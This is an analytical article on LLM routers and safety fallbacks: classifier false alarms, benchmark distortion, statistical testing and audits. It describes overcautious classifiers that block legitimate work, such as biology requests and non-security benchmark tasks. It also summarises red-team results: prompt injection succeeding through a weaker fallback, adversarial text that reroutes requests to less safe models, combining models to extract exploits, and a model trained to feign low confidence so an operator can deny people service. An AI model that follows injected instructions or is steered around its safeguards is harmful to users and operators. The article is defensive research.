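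OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that responses in several areas of mental health had become 65% to 80% less likely to fall short of its standards. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 responses found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgements, so the standard is somewhat uncertain.

These results mainly measure a retrained model. OpenAI introduced that model, the routing, wider access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks together, so the figures cannot show how much the routing helped. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the original model's answers with the reasoning model's on the same flagged conversations, and count the distressed users the router missed.

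### Lost work and unclear scores

A false alarm can reduce performance when the fallback model is less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's analysis, cites Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks such as physics simulation and computer-aided design. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Anthropic attributes the gap to its cybersecurity classifiers, but paddo notes that none of the tasks were about cybersecurity.

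The exact loss in score is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so if the two runs were independent, the 5.1-point gap would be only about 1.8 times its standard error. Anthropic also ran the test with an earlier, less precise classifier, and says the current cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false alarms than before.

Fallbacks also made it hard for outside testers to know which model they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Vals AI, a testing company, published two scores for Fable 5 on the GPQA Diamond science questions. The score was 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.6%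 when refusals counted as failures.

The difference means that Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to 37.6% of the questions, or about two fifths of all the correct answers credited to Fable 5. The higher score is closer to what people get in Anthropic's apps, and the lower score is closer to what a developer gets without setting up a fallback. Neither score measures Fable's own knowledge of science. On Vals AI's overall index, where few tasks triggered the classifiers, the two methods gave almost the same result, 75.1% and 74.9%.

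Leaving out the flagged questions does not solve the problem, because they differ from the rest. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the success rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The second group's tasks may have been harder, and switching models partway through may have caused some of the difference.

Anthropic defends its broad filters mainly by arguing that they let everyone else use the model while the company improved the classifiers. This is a good argument for accepting many false alarms at launch, but a weaker one for keeping them. It also doesn't help biologists, because the classifiers still block the requests that are most useful to them.

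### When the fallback is the weak point

Once a classifier catches most dangerous requests, the system's safety depends mainly on the fallback model. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests, the fallback gives harmful help on 5% of those, and the main model does so on 10% of the rest. The system then gives harmful help on 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 10% = 5.05% of harmful requests. Improving the classifier to catch 99.9% barely changes this figure, whereas halving the fallback's rate almost halves it.

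Some harmful answers are often much worse than others, but this calculation treats them all as equally bad. If someone asks for help with a sophisticated cyberattack, a weak model's answer may be little better than a web search. But in *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward the user's private messages. Forwarding messages takes no special ability, so switching to a less capable model offers no protection, and that model may be easier to fool.

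Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 against prompt injection included the fallback. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, supplied the attacks. The first two rows below come from the model's system card, and the third comes from paddo's account of it.

| Attacks | Requests the fallback answered | Successes against the fallback | Successes against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
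| Automated attacker, coding tasks | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Stronger automated attacker, coding tasks | 64% | All the successful attacks | 0 of 2,826 |

The fallback made no difference on the fixed set but accounted for every success by the automated attackers. Anthropic acknowledges this, and paddo quotes its conclusion that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks is "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback answers some requests that Mythos would refuse.

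The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the models, because the classifiers decided which attacks each one received. Fable might also have failed on some of the attacks that went to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan trained the first automated attacker on earlier Claude models, which could favour attacks on an older fallback. Still, a designer should test the fallback on the requests the classifier sends it, as with any later model in a cascade. Adding probes that check for hidden instructions before the model acts on them cut the first automated attacker's overall success rate from 9.26% to 2.05%. For some categories, refusing outright, as Opus 5 does when someone tries to extract its reasoning, may be safer than falling back.

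People can also combine models themselves. According to paddo, testers at Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours trying and failing to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but got four when they added a second, weaker model. So even if each model is safe by itself, someone may be able to cause harm by combining several.

### Manipulating the router

Anthropic built its classifiers to resist attack, but most routers designed to save money lack this protection. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues showed this in *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) by finding short pieces of text that, when added to almost any request, made a router send it to the more expensive model. The method worked on routers whose design the attacker did not know, including commercial ones, and did not reduce the quality of the answers. Simply stating that a question was complex did not work well. A customer who pays a flat fee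 per question could use the method to get the expensive model cheaply, and a saboteur could use it to run up a company's bill.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on four routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, both now old. Attackers could push easy requests up to the strong model to waste money, hard requests down to the weak one to degrade the answers, or harmful requests down to a model less likely to refuse them. Pushing requests up worked best, and one router failed every time on nearly all the benchmarks.

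The most dangerous of these attacks steers harmful requests to the weaker model. On a set of 250 harmful prompts, many of them disguised by known jailbreak methods, attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against GPT-4o and 76% of the time against Mixtral. The routers' thresholds sent half of the prompts to each model. If that split were unrelated to which prompts each model would refuse, about 43% would succeed without any manipulation of the router. A company that adds a cheap model can therefore make its system much less safe even if nobody attacks the router.

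Zhang and colleagues also cite a reported case in which a short phrase before a harmful request led GPT-5's router to choose a faster and less secure model. In Anthropic's system, the stronger model is the more dangerous one, so an attacker instead wants to avoid being sent to the weaker model.

### Whether defences survive new attacks

One defence is to reject text that looks unnatural. Shafran and colleagues found that this caught the first version of their attack, but they could then produce natural-looking text that still fooled the routers. They suggest instead looking for users whose requests reach the expensive model unusually often.

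Zhang and colleagues developed a detector, also called *RerouteGuard*, that compares each request with several ordinary ones and decides by majority vote whether it is suspicious. It detected over 99% of existing attacks, with an average false-alarm rate below 2.5%. At 2.5%, a service with 10,000 ordinary requests a day would wrongly flag 250 of them.

The detection rate is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who knows how it works, because that attacker can look for text that fools both the detector and the router, as Shafran and colleagues did with the filter. Anthropic likewise warns that tests on known attacks can give a false sense of security. When Opus 4.8 served as Fable 5.1's fallback, fewer than one in a thousand of the known attacks succeeded against it, but almost one in ten of the first automated attacker's did. This shows that a low success rate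 on a fixed set of attacks does not rule out a much higher one elsewhere. It does not measure how much adapting helps, because the tasks differed and the automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. On the fixed set of attacks, the chance of at least one success against Fable 5.1 rose from 0.1% with one attempt to 1.0% with fifteen. The first automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Fewer than one in ten of its attempts worked, but it succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios.

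For the same reason, a statistical guarantee on a threshold offers little protection against manipulation. It assumes that new requests resemble the calibration set, but an attacker looks for requests on which the system fails and can send them repeatedly. Ordinary changes in the inputs also violate this assumption, though not deliberately. Limiting the number of attempts or examining a user's requests together addresses such attacks directly. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

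A more robust approach is to rely less on the router for safety. If every model in the pool meets the safety standard for every request it could receive, someone who manipulates the router can waste money or lower quality, but cannot reach an unsafe model. If only some users may use a dangerous capability, the system can check their permission separately, so that nothing written in a request can grant access.

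### Abstention as an excuse

The operator of a model can also abuse routing. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes how a dishonest institution could train a model to output low confidence for people the institution does not want to serve, then cite that low confidence as the reason for denying them service. Suppose a bank's model is right about 95% of loan applicants from one district but outputs only 60% confidence for them. If the bank requires 80% confidence, it rejects or delays all of these applicants. Accuracy tests would not reveal this, because the model's predictions are still accurate.

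As a remedy, *Confidential Guardian* proposes comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on an independent set of examples. A model that is 95% accurate where it reports 60% confidence is suspiciously underconfident. A bank could try to give the auditor false confidence scores, so the method also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show cryptographically that the scores came from the deployed model without revealing how that model works. The auditor still needs enough labelled examples from the affected district.

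## Testing a router, and what happens when the inputs change

Even a router that nobody manipulates may do no better than one model used for everything. To find out, a designer has to compare the two on requests that weren't used to build the router. The result may stop being true after launch, because users send new kinds of requests, providers update their models, and the designer adds models to the pool.

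### Choosing a fair baseline

The usual baseline is the best single model, but researchers identify it in different ways. LLMRouterBench (Li et al.) uses the model with the highest average accuracy, identified in hindsight from results the routers could not see.

If the baseline is whichever single model scored best on the test, luck will tend to inflate its score. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. On a test of 100 questions, the higher of their two scores will average about 82%. A router with a true accuracy of 81% would therefore usually seem worse than the best single model, even though it is more accurate than either one.

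The advantage can be much larger when the test requests differ from the training requests. In the running example, a designer who had seen only routine requests would choose model A. If the test requests were all hard, A would get 53% right, while the hindsight baseline, model B, would get 90% right.

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured this effect for routers meant to avoid harmful answers. They used stored responses from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories, and counted a response as harmful if either of two AI judges did. They divided the categories into five groups and tested the router on each group after training it on the other four, so every test request came from a category the router had not been trained on. They compared the router with two fixed models. One had the lowest harm rate on the training groups, so a designer could have chosen it. The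 other had the lowest harm rate on the test group. The table shows averages over 200 random pools of models of each size, except for the full pool of 44.

| | 2 models | 3 models | 5 models | 44 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, baseline chosen in hindsight | 18.7% | 12.8% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Harm rate, baseline chosen on training data | 23.0% | 19.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Router compared with the hindsight baseline (points) | +3.6 | +5.4 | +7.3 | +8.2 |
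| Router compared with the training-data baseline (points) | −0.7 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −3.1 |

With two models, the router's harm rate was 0.036 higher than the hindsight baseline's but 0.007 lower than that of the baseline chosen on training data. Only the second baseline was available to the designer as an alternative to the router.

Even so, choosing a model for each request contributed almost nothing to this gain. In 82% to 91% of the combinations of pool and test group, the router sent every request to the same model as the training-data baseline, and the median difference was zero. Nearly all of the average gain came from cases where the router sent every request to a single model other than the baseline's.

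When Bhatti and Vaddina instead split the requests at random, so that the test categories also appeared in training, the advantage of hindsight for two models fell from more than 4 points to 0.3. The router then beat the hindsight baseline by 2.4 points. Most of the benefit of routing disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of request.

The size of the hindsight effect is uncertain. For the full pool, it was 11.3 points when either judge's verdict counted, but 1.2 points under one judge alone. Only three of seven collections of safety tests met a criterion the researchers had set in advance. In LLMRouterBench's data, hindsight made no difference with the full pool of 20 models. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend fixing the baseline on training data and reporting the hindsight comparison separately.

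Routers do not always beat a fair baseline. *Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) also used training questions to choose its baseline, a single model from a pool of 66. A basic router did worse than that model on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the router captured about 8% of the oracle's possible gain, and its lead was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

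Part of the difficulty was that models often tied. On the GPQA science questions, an average of 35 of the 66 models shared the top score, and only 1.1% of questions had a single best model. A test should therefore score the answer the router obtains, not whether it named the "best" model. If 35 models are right and the test labels one of them at random as the best, a router that always finds a right answer will match the label only once in 35 tries on average.

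### Simple rules that a router should beat

A router meant to save money also has to be more accurate than a random mix of two models that costs the same. Suppose a cheap model is right 80% of the time and costs 1 per request, and a strong model is right 90% of the time and costs 21. Sending each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, gives 85% accuracy at an average cost of 11, so a router that costs 11 per request needs to exceed 85%.

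*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to six commercial routers in 14 settings. None beat a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same cost. They fell short by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, although the smallest gap was within the margin of error. The choice of models probably explains much of this, because Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less. The paper's own router, which used the same two models, also did no better than the random mix.

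Another simple rule assigns one model to each type of task. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested 14 models twice on 294 questions and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Routing by a fixed table of task types and languages got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69. These figures are optimistic because Lee used the same questions to choose the table's entries. Still, a designer can build such a table in an afternoon and should know whether a learned router improves on it.

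Many routers seem to learn little more than such a table contains, as tests on shared data have shown. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) released more than 405,000 stored results so that researchers could compare routers on the same data. On LLMRouterBench, Li and colleagues found that the leading methods performed about equally well and came close to matching the choice of the best model for each dataset. When at most three of the 20 small models were right, two of the leading routers picked a correct one less than a quarter of the time. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of 21 methods, the average gap between the top five was 0.22 points.

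In Li and colleagues' tests with larger models, the best router improved average accuracy by up to 4% over the best single model, or cut costs by up to 31.7% without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, but it chose from its own pool of models, so the gap may reflect the models as well as the routing.

Small differences like these need a paired test. *RouteJudge* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which ignores requests on which both systems do equally well. If a router wins on a requests and the baseline wins on b, the statistic is

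(|a − b| − 1)² ÷ (a + b)

Suppose that on 1,000 questions, only the router is right on 60 and only the baseline is right on 40. The router is 2 points more accurate, but the statistic is 19² ÷ 100 = 3.61, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Someone who tries many routers and reports the best needs even stronger evidence. Shihab and colleagues calculated intervals that allow for this choice. For the best of eleven policies on MMLU, the interval for the gain over the best single model ran from zero to 17.5 points.

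### Routers that collapse onto one model

A router can also get a respectable score while ignoring the requests. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) found in *When LLM Routers Overpay* that as the budget on RouterBench rose, several routers sent almost everything to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive of its eleven models. An oracle that chose the cheapest of the equally good models picked GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions.

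On 94.7% of the RouterBench questions, models with different prices did equally well, so the routers had many chances to overpay. Lai and colleagues split each router's score for a model into the model's average over all requests and a part that varied with the request. In one type of router, the full scores favoured the more expensive of two equally good models 97.6% of the time. The averages alone did so 98.6% of the time, but the part that varied with the request did so less than half the time. Removing the general preference for strong models often led to more wrong answers, so Lai and colleagues trained a router to prefer the cheaper model only when the answers were about equally good.

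Collapse onto a weak model is more dangerous. Garg and Sagtani trained three routers on examples in which the smallest of four models was the correct choice 79.3% of the time. All three learned to choose it almost always, and replacing the features of the requests with random numbers gave the same accuracy. The score of about 79% looked reasonable, but it dropped to 39.2% on medical exam questions, although the largest model could answer 83.3% of them correctly. Giving the rarer choices more weight in training made a router use all four models, but it then matched the correct choice only 41.6% of the time.

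*RouteJudge* provides a simple check for collapse. If p_m is the share of requests sent to model m, out of M models, the normalised entropy is

−Σ p_m log₂ p_m ÷ log₂ M

The normalized entropy of a router's choices equals 1 if the router uses all the models equally and 0 if it uses only one. With four models that receive 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of requests, it is 0.12. A low value is only a warning, because one model may be best for nearly every request.

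### When the grading is wrong

Besides distorting the co-failure rate, grading errors can make individual models look better or worse than they are. Garg and Sagtani compared an AI judge's marks with the official answers to multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, the judge gave the largest model full marks on 58.3% of questions, but the model chose the right option in 82.1% of its readable answers. A length limit had cut off 65% of the responses on this test, which often lowered their marks. On the medical questions, the judge gave full marks to 88.8% of the largest model's answers when only 83.3% were right, apparently because it rewarded confident medical prose.

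A router trained on a judge's marks learns the judge's mistakes. Moving from the smallest model to the largest improved accuracy on MMLU by 15.9 points according to the judge's marks, but by 28.9 points according to the official answers. The training labels therefore understated how often the larger model was worth using.

Scores contain some noise even when the grading is correct. Lee repeated the whole experiment with identical settings, including those meant to remove randomness, and 5.37% of the scores changed. Five models ranked first depending on the scoring rule and language, so it was unclear which single model was best.

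Fowler and colleagues' repeated runs showed that luck also accounts for part of the oracle's gain. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) compares the oracle's apparent gain with the gain that remains after randomly redistributing the stored responses. For lightly trained models, much of the gain also appeared by chance, and no practical rule for choosing among the models clearly beat the best single model.

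### What each kind of change breaks

Moslem and Kelleher found that researchers had tested few routing methods on requests unlike the training data. Different changes invalidate different parts of a guarantee.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | What the designer must measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of familiar requests | Each model's error rate on each kind | Overall error rate, coverage and reviewers' workload |
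| New kind of request | Error rates on the familiar kinds | The router's choices and every model's errors on the new kind |
| Updated model | Results for the other models on the same requests | The updated model's errors, and what reaches the other models |
| New model in the pool | Older models' errors on a fixed set of requests | The new model's errors, and older models' errors on what they now receive |

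If the mix in the running example shifts to 400 routine and 600 hard requests, the system's error rate under perfect routing rises from 5.2% to 6.8%, which may exceed a limit set on the overall rate.

A new kind of request can push one model's error rate over its limit, as misrouting can. If the router mistakes 100 new requests for routine ones and A gets 40% of them wrong, A's error rate across those 100 and 540 truly routine requests is about 7.9%. Wang and colleagues note a related weakness in routers that recognise only the source of a question. If the mathematics problems in training were hard, such a router may send trivial sums to the strongest model.

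A model update breaks exchangeability even when the requests stay the same, because the old labels describe a different model. A designer can detect an unannounced update by regularly running a private set of questions and counting how many scores change. Lee found that an average of 5.37% of scores differ between runs. At that rate, about 54 of 1,000 scores would change without an update, and more than about 68 would be suspicious. The designer should first measure the model's normal rate, since it may differ from Lee's average. The count can also reveal an update that leaves overall accuracy the same but moves the errors to other subjects.

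Adding a model can change the measured error rates of the older ones. Suppose model A handles 600 routine requests and gets 12 wrong, an error rate of 2%. A new model then takes over 300 of those requests, all of which A would have answered correctly. A still makes 12 errors, but now on only 300 requests, so its error rate doubles to 4%. A now exceeds a 3% limit that it used to meet, although the system may be no worse.

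### Repairs and their assumptions

*Reweighting* corrects for a change in the mix of requests by weighting each calibration example by the new share of its kind of request divided by the old share. If routine requests fall from 60% to 30% and hard ones rise from 40% to 70%, the weights are 0.5 and 1.75. The 12 errors on routine requests and 40 on hard ones then count as 12 × 0.5 + 40 × 1.75 = 76 in 1,000, so the error rate for the new mix is 7.6%.

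Reweighting requires only the new share of each kind of request, not new answers from experts. But it assumes that error rates within each kind have not changed, so it cannot correct for an updated model. It also requires enough old examples of every kind that now arrives, and is impossible for a kind with none. If only 10 of the 1,000 calibration requests were hard and 70% of new ones are, each hard example gets a weight of 70. The weighted estimate is then about as precise as one from 20 equally weighted examples.

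*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjusts the system's caution after each request. An error here means that the conformal set of possible answers leaves out the right one. With a target error rate α, it updates its current setting α_t by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the steps. A lower setting produces larger, more cautious sets. If α is 10% and γ is 0.01, each error lowers the setting by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001, so the setting stays level when one request in ten is an error.

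Gibbs and Candès proved that this works for any sequence of requests, however the distribution shifts. If the setting starts at 10% in this example, the average error rate over T requests differs from the target by at most 91 ÷ T. That limit is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 requests and 0.9 after 10,000. It applies to the average over time, so the errors could all fall in one week or on one group of patients. The method also needs the right answer after each request, which a hospital may not have for months.

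*Recalibration* uses fresh labelled examples to choose a new threshold or repeat a certificate. It works for any kind of change, as long as conditions stay stable while the designer collects the examples and uses the result. Certifying a 1% error limit requires 299 error-free examples, which take ten days to collect at 30 labels a day. Keeping the total chance of a false certificate to 5% across twelve monthly tests raises the requirement to 546 examples each month.

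A *stopping rule* sets when to withdraw a model while new evidence is being collected. One version, based on Abraham Wald's sequential tests, can check a 2% error limit after every labelled answer. A score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 4 after each wrong answer and by 0.939 after each right one. The designer withdraws the model if the score reaches 20. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at an 8% error rate divided by its probability at 2%. If the true error rate stays at or below 2%, the chance of ever withdrawing the model is at most 5%. If it is 8% from the start, withdrawal usually takes around 60 to 70 labelled answers.

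A long period of good performance makes this rule slow to react. After 200 answers with two errors, the score is so close to zero that a rise in the error rate to 8% would take about 240 more answers to detect. The designer can restart the score at fixed times, but has to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

Another precaution is to abstain on unfamiliar requests. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, studied a stream in which someone may insert any number of arbitrary inputs among ordinary ones. They proved that for any method, there is a stream of 10,000 inputs on which it makes at least about 3 errors on average or abstains needlessly on at least 50 ordinary inputs. The limits guaranteed for their own method are much higher than this minimum, but the share of inputs it handles badly shrinks towards zero as the stream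 gets longer. The method assumes that the right answers follow one fixed rule from a family simple enough to learn.

### Outcomes that the router never sees

Routing also limits the evidence about models that are not chosen. If A handles every routine request, there is no record of how B would have done. An update might cut B's error rate on these requests from 10% to 2%, but the router would still send them to A. Similarly, when a model abstains and nobody checks its unused answer, the designer cannot tell whether abstaining was necessary.

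If B receives only hard requests, its accuracy on routine ones remains unknown no matter how many such records are collected. Yu and Blanchard extended their method to streams in which the system learns the right answer only when it does not abstain, but the extension requires the same strong assumption about a fixed rule.

A random audit fills the gap directly. The designer picks some requests at random, runs the other models on them as well, and has a person grade every answer. Users still receive the answer the router chose, so the audit avoids the risk, present in the online method described earlier, of giving them a randomly chosen answer.

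Suppose the designer wants to know whether the updated B meets a 5% error limit on routine requests, with 95% confidence. Using the Clopper–Pearson bound, B passes if it makes at most 9 errors in 311 audited answers. It will pass about 90% of the time if its true error rate is 2%, and just under 5% of the time if its true error rate is 5%. An audit of 59 answers could also certify B, but only if it found no errors, which would happen about 30% of the time if B's true error rate were 2%.

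If the service receives 6,000 routine requests a day, auditing 0.5% of them gives 30 answers a day, so collecting 311 takes 11 days. A kind of request that arrives only 50 times a day would need a much higher audit rate. At 0.5%, collecting 311 answers would take more than three years, whereas auditing every request would take a week.

When audit rates differ, the designer has to weight each result by one divided by its audit rate. Suppose 60,000 routine and 40,000 hard requests arrive in a month, and the designer audits A on 1% of the routine requests and 10% of the hard ones. A gets 12 of the 600 audited routine requests wrong and 1,880 of the 4,000 audited hard ones. The unweighted error rate is 41%, because the audit contains too many hard requests. Weighting gives 12 × 100 + 1,880 × 10 = 20,000 errors in 100,000 requests, or 20%, which is A's true error rate on this mix.

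The designer must choose which requests to audit without considering how difficult they look, unless the audit rates for different difficulty levels are fixed in advance. Auditing only complaints or low-confidence answers would miss confident errors that nobody reported. Auditing an agent also requires live runs, so the second model has to work on a separate copy of the files and tools.
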